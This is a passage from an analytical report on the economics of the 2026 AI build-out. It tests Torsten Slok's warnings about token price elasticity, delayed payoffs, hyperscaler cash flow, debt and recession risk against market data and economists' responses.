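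Those models can hurt American sellers without taking many of their customers, because buyers who could switch can bargain harder, and an AI developer may cut its prices to keep them. In September OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that after an 80% price cut, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna model cost less than some Chinese rivals. At the lower price, OpenAI has to sell five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue from the model. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic, whose customers on Ramp still paid 90 cents per million tokens, compared with 48 cents for OpenAI's. Kharazian thought that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that its advantage was shrinking.

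A discount on OpenRouter shows why sellers cut prices even if the industry as a whole gains little. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, a temporary discount raised the share of two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens. About three-quarters of that gain came from competitors, which lost 5.3 percentage points, while OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. Use of the discounted models was even higher after the offer ended, though OpenRouter attributed this mostly to a few very large customers.

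A single company can therefore face an elasticity well above 1 even when the market's elasticity is close to 1, because much of its extra volume comes from rivals. When those rivals cut their prices too, the company loses the share it gained, and prices stay low.

### Testing the October notes

Slok returned to the subject on October 20 in Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, where he took slower growth in token spending as a sign that the appetite for computing power "may exist only when compute is effectively free". Ma reported that he described the demand curve as flat and highly sensitive to price. Slok also argued that the case for AI has a "core economic flaw" in that producing more computing power costs more than the benefit it brings to users.

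A flat demand curve means that demand is highly sensitive to price, so sellers who cut their prices should see total spending rise. If demand were as Slok described it, the summer's price falls should have produced a surge in spending. He instead cited a slowdown, and slower spending while prices fall is a sign that demand has become less sensitive to price.

Slok's two claims are consistent only if demand is sensitive to price when prices are high and insensitive when they are low, as in the example of the 100 uses. Revenue in that example is highest at 50 cents, because a higher price loses too many customers and a lower one gains too few. Sellers' revenue therefore has a limit, which may be lower than the cost of the data centers. Slok didn't put the argument this way, but this version is the one that deserves testing.

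Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and the average price fell by 83%, so spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four weeks, use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed, which implies an elasticity of about 1.

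In the same data, the growth of spending had fallen to about zero. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, wrote instead that the elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". If the elasticity were zero, customers would buy no extra tokens when the price fell, and spending would drop as fast as the price. That would be far worse for sellers than what happened.

None of these figures is a true elasticity, though, because they attribute all the growth in use to lower prices. AI models also improved and more companies adopted them, so use would have grown even if prices had not fallen. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, makes the same simplification when he calculates that a 1% price cut brings 4.3% more tokens on Ramp. Dubach reports that economists who tried to isolate the effect of price, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's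 Azure, put the short-run elasticity "just above one" and saw little scope for the Jevons paradox. By that estimate, cheaper tokens would not ruin the sellers, but they would not raise revenue enough to pay for the data centers either. The additional revenue would have to come from AI becoming more useful or reaching more customers.

Slok's claim about marginal cost and benefit is harder to defend as he stated it. A business buys tokens until the next one is worth no more than its price, so if the price covers the cost of serving that token, the benefit does too. The claim can be true only if sellers charge less than the cost of serving, as they may do with heavy users on flat subscriptions. But Tunguz puts the gross margins of frontier developers above 40%, so serving customers takes less than 60% of their revenue.

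The developers lose money because of their other costs. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Slok put the operating margin of companies that make models and applications at −59%. With a gross margin of 40%, such a company would spend up to $60 to serve customers who pay $100, and about $99 more on research, training, sales and administration. The operating margin supports his August statement that AI profits "are currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers". But it reflects all of a company's costs, and a company can lose money overall while each additional token it sells reduces the loss.

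On October 22, in Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too*, Slok cited Ramp data showing that venture capital backs 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders, compared with 13% of median spenders. He concluded that these startups pay for computing power with investors' money instead of their own earnings. If they also account for 80% of the top 1%'s spending, and the top 1% provides 80% of the two developers' enterprise revenue, almost two-thirds of that revenue comes from venture-backed companies.

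That is a risk, since startups could cut back sharply if investors stopped funding them. But startups with venture investors can also have revenue. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found that many heavy spenders sell products built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and that these companies' sales were accelerating. When such a startup sells its product for more than the tokens cost, its customers are paying for the tokens. To show circularity, Slok would need data on the startups' sales and losses. Ramp's customers are also disproportionately technology companies, and its corporate card data leave out purchases that large companies make through direct contracts and cloud marketplaces. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those channels, according to Tunguz, so the share of venture-backed customers is probably lower than in Ramp's data.

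### Scarce chips and cheap tokens

Five weeks before Slok's June note, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about demand. It estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce at the end of 2025 if they all ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6. The estimate ranged from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much text the model has to read for each answer. It put demand at current prices between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, so any spare capacity would not last long. If demand were a fifth of capacity, for example, it would catch up in about a year and a half at these rates.

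The tenfold figure is the weak part of the estimate. It comes mainly from the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed while the prices of many models were falling. Some of the growth was therefore a response to cheaper tokens, but a forecast of shortage should be based on how fast demand grows at a constant price. Providers also can't process more tokens than their chips can produce. If processing grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, either many chips had been idle or the average token came to need about two-thirds less computing. Epoch AI acknowledges that price changes affect its figures and that more efficient models probably made the growth possible.

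Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise prices for the most capable models and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. This is close to what happened. The average price halved by September, yet Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Computing power also stayed scarce. Tunguz quotes Alphabet's Sundar Pichai as saying in the second quarter that the company was "supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy as expecting too little capacity through 2027. In November, Tunguz reported that rents for AI chips at specialized cloud companies had risen by 48% in a year. One of Slok's colleagues at Apollo, a partner who leads its thematic investing, also saw a shortage in *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026), published two weeks before the note on the ROI runway.

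Rising chip rents are a problem for Slok's claim about the hyperscalers in particular. Falling token prices hurt the AI developers that rent chips before they hurt the hyperscalers that own them. In 2026, chip owners could charge more even as tokens got cheaper. Developers coped by using smaller models, reusing earlier answers, and sending easy questions to cheaper models. Tunguz thinks these savings outpaced the rise in rents. If cheap tokens leave developers unable to pay their rent, the hyperscalers will lose revenue too, but later than Slok's note suggests.

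### What AI companies earn

Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tunguz's summary of its IPO filing. Existing customers spent nine times as much as a year before, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the total and new customers for the rest. Growth came mainly from businesses that had already tried the product, which is hard to reconcile with Slok's claim of a "growing reluctance to pay for AI services".

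Tunguz also sees evidence of high elasticity in these accounts. After the Opus 4.5 model lowered the cost of a task in November 2025, Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132%. But Opus 4.5 was also a new model, and tokenmaxxing followed within months, so the lower price can't explain all of the jump.

OpenAI's enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July. Roytburg thought the growth seemed to come from a larger market share, in which case other sellers lost some of that revenue. Friar said she would like to charge for completed work instead of tokens. If a customer pays a fixed amount for a resolved complaint or a finished piece of software, a fall in the token price lowers the AI developer's costs without reducing its revenue, at least until a rival offers the same work for less.

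Cloud companies' token volumes are easier to track than their AI revenue. Dubach reports that Google's services for developers processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. Revenue from these services rose only if the average price per token fell by less than 78%.

These sums are still small compared with the cost of the build-out. By Dubach's figures, five hyperscalers spent about $330 billion on capital projects in the first half of 2026, some 20 times Anthropic's revenue in that period. The two amounts don't have to match, because data centers last for years and serve many other customers, but revenue needs to keep growing quickly for a long time to justify spending on that scale. Anthropic's figures end on June 30, the day of Slok's note, before most of the fall in prices. At early September prices, Anthropic had to sell 28%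 more tokens than at the start of August to earn the same revenue from Ramp's customers, and OpenAI had to sell 61% more.

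## How a late payoff would lower share prices and spread to the economy

If AI revenue grows too slowly to justify the build-out, the sellers' shares should fall, but Slok never calculated by how much. On simple assumptions, if the payoff were five years away instead of five months, a company that gets half its value from AI gains would lose about 18% of its share price. In his July 9 sequel, Slok described how such a fall could end in a recession. By the autumn of 2026, some of the cash-flow strain and borrowing he had described was visible, but it was much less certain that lower share prices would lead to a recession.

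### What a delay does to a share price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Investors pay less for profits that arrive later, because they could invest the money elsewhere in the meantime and because distant profits are less certain. The yearly return they require is the discount rate. At a rate of 10%, $110 expected in a year is worth $100 today. In general:

present value = future profit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

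A company's share price should equal the sum of these present values over all future years, divided by the number of shares.

Moving a gain from five months away to five years away delays it by 55 months, or about 4.6 years. At 10%, it loses 1 − 1/1.10^4.6, or about 35%, of its present value. If half a company's value rests on such gains and the rest doesn't change, the share price falls by about 18%. The result depends heavily on the discount rate and on how much of the company's value comes from AI:

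| Discount rate | Loss on the AI gains | Price fall if they are 25% of value | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7% | 27% | 7% | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 10% | 35% | 9% | 18% | 27% | 35% |
| 13% | 43% | 11% | 21% | 32% | 43% |

If investors expect the payoff in 15 months, the middle of the range Slok attributed to optimists in February, the fall is 15% rather than 18%.

The table also assumes that the company stays 4.6 years behind its old path forever. If its customers caught up after a slow start, it would lose only the early gains. At a 10% discount rate, gains that would have grown by 5% a year would then lose 19% of their value instead of 35%, and the share price would fall by a little under 10%. A permanently smaller gain, which Slok's October notes suggest, could be worse than a late one. If half the AI gains never came, the company would lose 25% of its value.

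The loss can also be gradual. Suppose investors keep believing that the payoff is five months away and are wrong every month. The AI part of the share price then stays level instead of rising by 10% a year. After 4.6 years, shareholders are as far behind as if the price had dropped by 35% on the first day, even though it never crashed. A "painful repricing" requires many investors to change their minds at about the same time.

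Slok's chart shows expected earnings and earnings under slow adoption drifting apart. It illustrates this argument and is not a forecast from data. Its note describes the gap between the two paths as "repricing risk", but a gap in earnings can be much larger than the resulting fall in price. A company that earns 10 a year and trades at 20 times its earnings is worth 200. If its profits were 4 below expectations in each of the next four years and then caught up, its value would fall by only about 13, or 6%. The chart ends in 2029, too early to show whether earnings under slow adoption catch up.

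### Why some delayed revenue never arrives

Chips wear out or become outdated, so a data center that waits for customers loses some of its revenue for good. Suppose a company pays 100 for chips that can earn 30 a year for five years, and the customers arrive two years late:

| Case | Total revenue | Present value at 10% | Value after the cost of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers arrive on time | 150 | 114 | +14 |
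| All revenue arrives two years late | 150 | 94 | −6 |
| The first two years' revenue is lost | 90 | 62 | −38 |

Discounting alone turns a small gain into a small loss. The loss becomes severe only because the chips age while they wait.

Chips are only part of the investment, however. Slok's paper for the European Central Bank's forum puts a data center's useful life at 20 years, which is reasonable for the building and its power connection but not for the chips inside. Few chips lacked customers in late 2026, when computing power was scarce and chip rental prices were rising. The greater risk is in the chips that companies have ordered for 2027 and 2028, though a company that expects weak demand can order fewer.

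### Where else the money could come from

Slok's claim that the value of AI companies rests "entirely" on rising margins at the S&P 493 corresponds to the last column of the first table. The claim may be nearly right for a loss-making AI developer, if "the S&P 493" means paying customers in general, but it can't be right for Alphabet or Meta, which already earn large profits from other businesses.

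Advertising is the clearest alternative source of AI revenue. Meta took in $63.06 billion from ads in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). It showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. Meta credited its AI-powered recommendation and advertising systems, though a growing audience and a strong economy probably helped too. Many of the advertisers are in the S&P 493, but they will pay more for better ads even if their own margins stay flat.

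Revenue from consumers is less certain. *Alphabet财报* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has a billion users, but their use of it can take business away from Google's older products. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and that one fund manager feared AI was "cannibalizing the franchise". AI revenue that only replaces search revenue doesn't add to Alphabet's value.

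Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the same quarter, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, credited demand from AI labs, capital markets, financial firms and other businesses. Some of those customers are S&P 493 companies, and some are startups that compete with them. If a startup uses AI to take work from an established insurer, the cloud company gets paid while the insurer's margin falls. AI labs are a weaker source of demand because their investors fund part of their spending, and customers must eventually fund it instead.

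A late payoff at the S&P 493 would still hurt the sellers of AI, but it would affect only part of their value.

### How expensive shares were in late 2026

The S&P 500 looked relatively cheap by one common measure and expensive by another. On November 5, it traded at 17.7 times the profits that analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). This was the lowest ratio since November 2023 and below the ten-year average of 19.1. But the CAPE ratio, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, was 40.3, the highest since late 1999, according to Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026).

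The measures differ because profits have risen so much. Together they imply that analysts expected the next year's profits to be more than double the ten-year average. Shares were fairly cheap if companies made those profits and kept making them, but very expensive if profits returned to their past level. If profits came in only 7% below forecast, the index would be back at its ten-year average ratio. Companies were still beating forecasts in early November, but by only 2.7%, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

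The forward ratio had also fallen sharply. Expected profits had risen by 34% during 2026 and prices by only 7%, so investors were paying about 20% less for each dollar of expected profit than in January. That doesn't look like growing confidence in a fast payoff, but it doesn't show that investors had lost faith in AI, because rising interest rates also lower the ratio. In the simplest valuation formula, where all profits go to shareholders and grow at a constant rate forever, the ratio equals 1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate). A rise of only 1.1 percentage points in the discount rate, or an equal fall in expected growth, would lower it from about 22 to 17.7.

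The same formula gives a rough upper limit for the share of the index's value that depends on growth. At a discount rate of 10%, profits that never grow are worth ten times one year's earnings. If the index trades at 17.7 times earnings, the other 7.7, or 44% of its value, must come from growth of every kind, including inflation. At a discount rate of 7%, that share is only 19%. So assuming that half the value comes from AI gains is too pessimistic for the index as a whole, though not necessarily for an individual AI company.

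But the low forward ratio gives less protection than it seems to, because the expected profits depend on AI spending. Chip makers' profits come largely from the hyperscalers' orders. If the hyperscalers cut those orders, the profit forecasts will fall, and shares that looked cheap will prove expensive. Slok warned of "front-loaded valuations", but by November the risk was more in the profit forecasts than in the ratio of share prices to those forecasts.

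Leger found the CAPE ratio a weak guide to returns over the next one to five years, so it is little help with timing. His model predicted that the S&P 500 would return 1.3% a year over 16 years, before inflation. That could result from a crash or from many years of weak returns.

### The chain in the July 9 note

In the sequel to his June note, Slok (2026) asked what would happen if the payoff came later than analysts assumed. His answer has four steps:

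1. The hyperscalers' cash flow and earnings disappoint. Revenue comes late, while the spending they have committed to and the depreciation on it arrive "on schedule".
2. The Magnificent Seven's shares fall and pull down chip makers, power companies, data center companies and the whole S&P 500.
3. The hyperscalers borrow more because their own cash no longer covers their spending. Their debts grow relative to their earnings, and rating agencies may downgrade them.
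4. The economy risks a recession, because AI has been "the one thing holding up both the economy and markets".

Slok gave no probability for any step. A long chain can be unlikely even when every step is plausible. For example, if each of four steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 24% chance.

### Spending and free cash flow

Analysts expected technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, almost double the $404 billion spent in 2025, and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Ehsan (2026) found in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that by the end of October the five largest technology companies together were spending more on AI than their operations brought in.

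Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter, but it invested $51.4 billion. Its free cash flow was therefore −$9.1 billion, down from −$5.9 billion in the second quarter. Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. Neither company reported a loss, and Alphabet still made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter because its accounts spread the cost of data centers over many years.

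Alphabet's results don't show that customers were slow to buy AI, since its cloud revenue was doubling, even though its cash shortfall resembles the disappointment Slok predicted. Analysts had expected free cash flow of −$2.7 billion, and the actual figure was lower even though Alphabet invested about $3.7 billion less than they had forecast. Its operations must therefore have brought in roughly $10 billion less cash than expected. Operating profit was only $2.6 billion below forecasts, so most of that gap probably came from the timing of its bill and tax payments. The analyst Luke Lango also saw difficulty paying for the build-out rather than a lack of demand.

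The first step has a weakness, because a hyperscaler can improve its free cash flow by building less. If Alphabet had kept its investment at the year-earlier level of $24 billion, its free cash flow would have been about $18 billion. A slow payoff could therefore eventually raise the hyperscalers' free cash flow and reduce revenue for the companies that sell them chips, turbines and construction work. How quickly this could happen depends on how much planned spending the hyperscalers have already promised to suppliers and landlords.

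They can't cut depreciation in the same way. If half of the nearly $2 trillion planned for 2026 and 2027 goes to chips that last six years and half to buildings and power equipment that last 20, the yearly depreciation would be about $217 billion, whether or not customers come. When Meta (2026) reported its 2025 results, it already expected infrastructure costs, including higher depreciation, to cause most of its expense growth in 2026.

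### From a few companies to the whole index

Slok wrote in his ECB paper that the ten largest companies made up more than 40% of the S&P 500 in June. If their share prices all fell by 18%, as in the first example, and nothing else changed, the index would lose about 7%. A correction usually means a fall of at least 10%. A 25% fall in the ten would be enough to cause one, as would an 18% fall in the ten combined with a 5% fall in all the others.

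Slok pointed out that index funds, which hold every company in proportion to its size, would spread the losses across many savers' portfolios at once. But the funds don't have to sell when prices fall unless savers withdraw their money.

The other companies' shares might not fall. Two of the causes that Slok named on July 9, cheaper tokens and the spread of Chinese models, hurt the sellers of AI but reduce costs for its buyers, so some of the value that the hyperscalers lose could move to the S&P 493. Slow adoption would not have this effect, because companies that don't use AI gain nothing from lower AI prices. The second step is therefore more plausible if AI is slow to help its users than if it merely becomes cheap.

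### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

The hyperscalers were borrowing heavily even while their revenue was growing fast, whereas Slok expected weak cash flow to force them into the bond market. The Bank of England expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, which indicate a low risk of default.

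AI's share of bond issuance looks far larger in Slok's ECB paper. He counted $140 billion of AI issuance in the investment-grade market in the first months of 2026, compared with $146 billion from everyone else. He used net issuance, which subtracts the bonds that companies repay. Older companies repay a great deal while the hyperscalers mostly add new debt, so AI's share is much larger on that measure. He also included AI borrowers other than the hyperscalers. The 8% figure better reflects what investors buy in a year, while Slok's figure better shows where the growth in debt comes from.

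The bonds alone shouldn't endanger the largest companies. At a rate of 5%, interest on $305 billion of bonds is about $15 billion a year, little more than a third of the cash Alphabet's operations produced in one quarter. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities, roughly equal to its long-term debt in June.

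Companies can also sell shares, which Slok's third step omits. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion that way in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Money raised this way doesn't have to be repaid, which reduces the risk of default, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. Meta was creating a new class of stock and said in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Borrowing and selling shares both become more expensive when investors lose confidence, so a fall in share prices could lead companies to cut spending.

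Obligations outside the bond market are a larger concern. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion, about five times the sector's spending in 2026. The total includes leases, purchase agreements, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It is the amount the companies might have to pay, not a forecast of losses, and much of it would pay for computing power or buildings. But the companies can't easily cancel these contracts if the payoff is late.

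A typical arrangement uses a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one project. The vehicle borrows money to build a data center and leases the center to a hyperscaler, whose guarantee reassures the lenders. The debt may stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet even though the hyperscaler carries much of the risk. Slok argued in his ECB paper that these lenders are safer than ordinary bondholders because they also have a claim on land and chips. That protection would weaken in a slump that made the borrower miss its payments, because the chips would lose value too. Apollo is a lender, so it has an interest in Slok's argument.

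The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, one company may finance a project, sell it equipment and buy its services. The report warned that these connections made stress increasingly likely to spread from one area to another. According to Dow Jones, it also said the commitments could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down", which is close to Slok's scenario.

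The Bank also described how forced selling could spread the losses, which Slok left out. Investors who lose money on shares may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their loans, and this could raise borrowing costs for everyone. Some hedge funds had already reduced their borrowing during the recent market swings, which made the swings worse.

However, the Bank did not predict a late payoff, and it found that the effects on other markets had been limited so far. Lenders had started charging lower-rated AI borrowers more, but a bond market should also respond to higher risk that way. Earlier in November, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, had said that a repricing of AI companies' shares and debt wasn't necessarily a concern and that the recent selling looked orderly, according to Sina's *英国央行副行长* (2026). The Bank is responsible for keeping the financial system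 working, and investors can lose a great deal without threatening that system.

### From a market fall to a recession

Estimates of how much the American economy depends on AI spending differ widely. In the newsletter *The One Engine*, scenarica attributed roughly three-quarters of growth in the first half of 2026 to data center and other AI construction. Goldman expected AI investment to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth over the whole year.

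Imports explain much of the difference. Technology companies are expected to spend $386 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to a little over 1% of American GDP. If all of that increase counted as American output, it would account for more than half of a year's growth of about 2%. But imported equipment doesn't count toward GDP, and if the spending stopped, chip manufacturers abroad would take much of the loss.

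Spending on AI may also have displaced other investment. The five largest builders of data centers could account for nearly a fifth of private investment by 2027, but total investment had not risen as a share of GDP because housing investment had shrunk. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis noted that data centers raise construction costs and might attract money that would otherwise go into housing. If AI investment fell, cheaper materials and lower interest rates could help homebuilders. Yglesias (2026) similarly argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the resources now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere.

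But they could sit idle for a while. Electricians can move from data centers to apartment blocks fairly easily, but builders need months or years to plan new projects, and a factory for server cooling systems can't make bricks. There would be time for this adjustment only if AI spending declined gradually instead of stopping suddenly.

Falling share prices could also reduce household spending. Dow Jones reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one November week, before prices partly recovered. If the loss had lasted and households had cut yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, consumption would have fallen by about $120 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. That would have slowed the economy noticeably but not caused a recession on its own. A much larger fall in share prices, combined with a drop in AI investment and tighter credit,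 could cause one.

Central banks could normally soften such a downturn by cutting interest rates, but inflation might prevent them from doing so. Inflation could also cause share prices to fall before anyone knew whether the AI payoff was late. In May, New York Fed researchers warned in Liberty Street Economics (2026) that higher inflation could "puncture asset valuations built on real but distant productivity gains". Distant gains are especially sensitive to interest rates. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 11%, a steady stream of profits that starts now loses 9% of its value, while one that starts in five years loses 13%. Raising rates to fight inflation would then add to the fall in share prices, while cutting them to support the markets would risk more inflation.

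## How economists, investors and commentators responded

Few of the economists who took up Slok's questions in 2026 thought AI had already paid off for the companies using it. They disagreed mainly about who would receive the gains and whether the economy could withstand a fall in AI shares. Analysts who defended those shares in July based their case on a shortage of memory chips, which is poor evidence about a payoff several years away. Slok's employer, Apollo, has money at stake because it lends to AI projects and sells alternatives to shares.

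### Late gains and public debt

On July 7, a week after Slok's June 30 note, Jim Reid, head of macroeconomic and thematic research at Deutsche Bank, said on Bloomberg Television that he had never seen anything with AI's potential for productivity. But he thought companies would need "a number of years" to embed it properly. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI's productivity gains are years away*, compared these remarks with Slok's note and wrote that Reid shared Slok's concern about valuations. Reid and Slok agree about the delay, but in his quoted remarks Reid discusses inflation, interest rates and public debt, not a repricing of AI companies.

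The June note leaves out the risk from debt. Reid expected AI to push prices up in the short and medium term, and considered many countries' debts already unsustainable. A productivity boom could let those countries grow out of their debts, but higher long-term interest rates would make them much harder to carry.

The danger is that interest rates rise before AI lifts growth. Suppose a government's debt equals one year's GDP and that ratio is stable. If the AI build-out raises the government's interest rate by one percentage point for five years, the debt grows by about 5% of GDP. If rates then return to normal and AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, the government needs roughly ten years to return to its original debt ratio. With a gain of 0.1 points, which is what Klement expects, it would need about 50 years. In practice the debt would rise more slowly, because governments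 pay the new rate only as old bonds mature.

In an October 23 column, Stephen Messer argued that the data won't show an AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. He was addressing the general puzzle of the missing gains, not Slok's "zero financial payoff" note, which appeared the next day.

Cost-cutting explains weak GDP better than it explains weak profits. If an insurer handles the same claims with 95 employees instead of 100, its output per hour and profit margin should rise at once, even though GDP doesn't grow until the other five find work elsewhere. Successful cost-cutting would therefore have raised margins at the S&P 493, unless competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers. If companies have been using AI mainly to cut costs, their flat margins suggest they haven't yet cut much.

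Messer's timeline of five to eight years is also less comforting for shareholders than it sounds. The gains would show up between 2027 and 2030 if the period began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or between 2031 and 2034 if it began with his column. Even the earliest date in the later range would match the five-year delay in Slok's bad case.

Investors can still do well after a long wait if the gain is large enough. Messer noted that OpenAI's valuation rose from $150 billion in late 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026. An investor who bought at the later price and wants a 10% annual return needs the company to be worth about $1.4 trillion after five years, or $1.8 trillion after eight.

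### Benefits that shareholders don't receive

Responding to the October 24 note, Brad DeLong accepted Slok's comparison of existing firms but expected the benefits of AI to reach its users and new businesses instead.

Much of what users gain from AI doesn't show up in profits or GDP. Messer described millions of people who can now consult a language model but never had access to a doctor, a lawyer or a tutor. If someone pays $20 for advice that is worth $200 to them, the seller records $20 of revenue and the other $180 isn't counted. New businesses are missing from Slok's chart because most of them aren't in the S&P 500. AI companies still earn money from these businesses, but a saver with an index fund owns the established firms and not the startups that take their customers.

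The internet is the usual precedent for AI. In October, Smith (2026) used it in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* to defend AI against Paul Krugman, who had predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Smith cited research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from fast connections, and noted that a productivity boom was already under way when Krugman made his prediction.

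All of that is compatible with Slok's warning. The Nasdaq Composite lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the internet kept becoming more useful. In one way, the precedent is worse for shareholders than Slok's scenario, because the crash came after the productivity gains had begun. Investors had paid too much for companies that would never earn most of those gains.

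*Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026) covers this possibility. Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, hosted Slok on his podcast in November, and they discussed a future in which AI raises productivity dramatically but doesn't earn enough profit to justify the investment. Kotlikoff thought this would end badly for American stockholders but be great for the country, unless the fall in share prices caused a recession.

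Suppose investors spend $1,000 billion on a build-out that benefits the country by $200 billion a year indefinitely, after upkeep. At a discount rate of 10%, those benefits are worth $2,000 billion today, twice the cost. Who gains depends on how much of the benefit the sellers of AI can keep:

| Sellers' share of the benefit | Sellers' yearly profit | Investors' gain or loss | Users' gain | Country's net gain |
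|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | $30 billion | −$700 billion | $1,700 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | 0 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 70% | $140 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1,000 billion |

The country's net gain is the same in every row, but investors lose most of their money in the first. Waiting longer wouldn't help them, because the profits they expect go to their customers. A delay in the benefits, however, would hurt everyone. If the benefits in the middle row began five years later, investors would lose about $380 billion, users would gain about $380 billion less, and the country's net gain would shrink to about $240 billion.

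DeLong's and Kotlikoff's arguments are therefore a good defense of AI's value to society, but not of AI shares. Their implications for shareholders can be worse than those of the June note, which at least allowed for a late boom in profits. The portion of AI's value that sellers keep depends mostly on competition, and the price war of 2026 was reducing it.

### Whether the economy depends on the boom

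Kotlikoff's exception, a recession, is the last step in Slok's July 9 note, and several economists have given reasons to doubt it.

The most detailed estimate of the boom's economic effect is in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), by Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He simulated the boom with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy and estimated that building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. By his estimate, data center construction and rising share prices, which encourage household spending, had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

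If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, the model would produce roughly the reverse, but faster. If the whole effect vanished within a year, growth of 2% a year would slow to about 1.4%, which is not a recession. This is hard to reconcile with Slok's description of AI as "the one thing holding up both the economy and markets". But Furman, like Slok, saw the main risk in the stock market, and he thought that losing the share gains could undo much of the added growth.

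Furman warned that this was a single model and not the definitive truth. Its near-symmetry is a limitation here, because the forced selling that the Bank of England described happens only when markets fall. The simulation also leaves out productivity gains. Furman believed that small gains were beginning, but wrote that the signs were debatable and visible only "if you squint".

His results give some support to Reid's worry about interest rates. The extra demand came when the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment and inflation was above target, so rates rose and held back housing.

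Krugman also didn't think that July's fall in chip shares pointed to an American recession, partly because so much AI investment goes to imported equipment. In *When the Chips Are Down*, he saw "a real crisis of faith" in AI and connected it with Chinese models that do most of what ChatGPT and Claude do for much less money. He used South Korea's share index as a gauge of expected spending on AI because the country makes many of the chips.

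People who hold the opposite view often reach it by subtracting data center construction from GDP growth and treating the remainder as what growth would have been without AI. Messer did this when he wrote that growth would look even flatter without that spending. In September, Matthew Yglesias criticized this method in his newsletter, Slow Boring, because it changes one part of the economy and holds everything else fixed. Furman's simulation avoids that mistake by letting interest rates and other investment adjust.

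Kotlikoff wrote that AI was on track to account for more than half of America's net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030. AI's share of net investment is much larger than its share of total investment because net investment excludes spending that merely replaces worn-out assets. If a country invests $100 and $75 of it is replacement, its net investment is $25. If AI accounts for $20 of the $100 and only $5 of that is replacement, AI makes up a fifth of all investment but 60% of net investment. The net share is the right measure for Kotlikoff's concern that the country is concentrating too much of its investment in AI. But it exaggerates how much current output would fall if the AI build-out stopped, since replacing an old machine creates as much work as buying an additional one.

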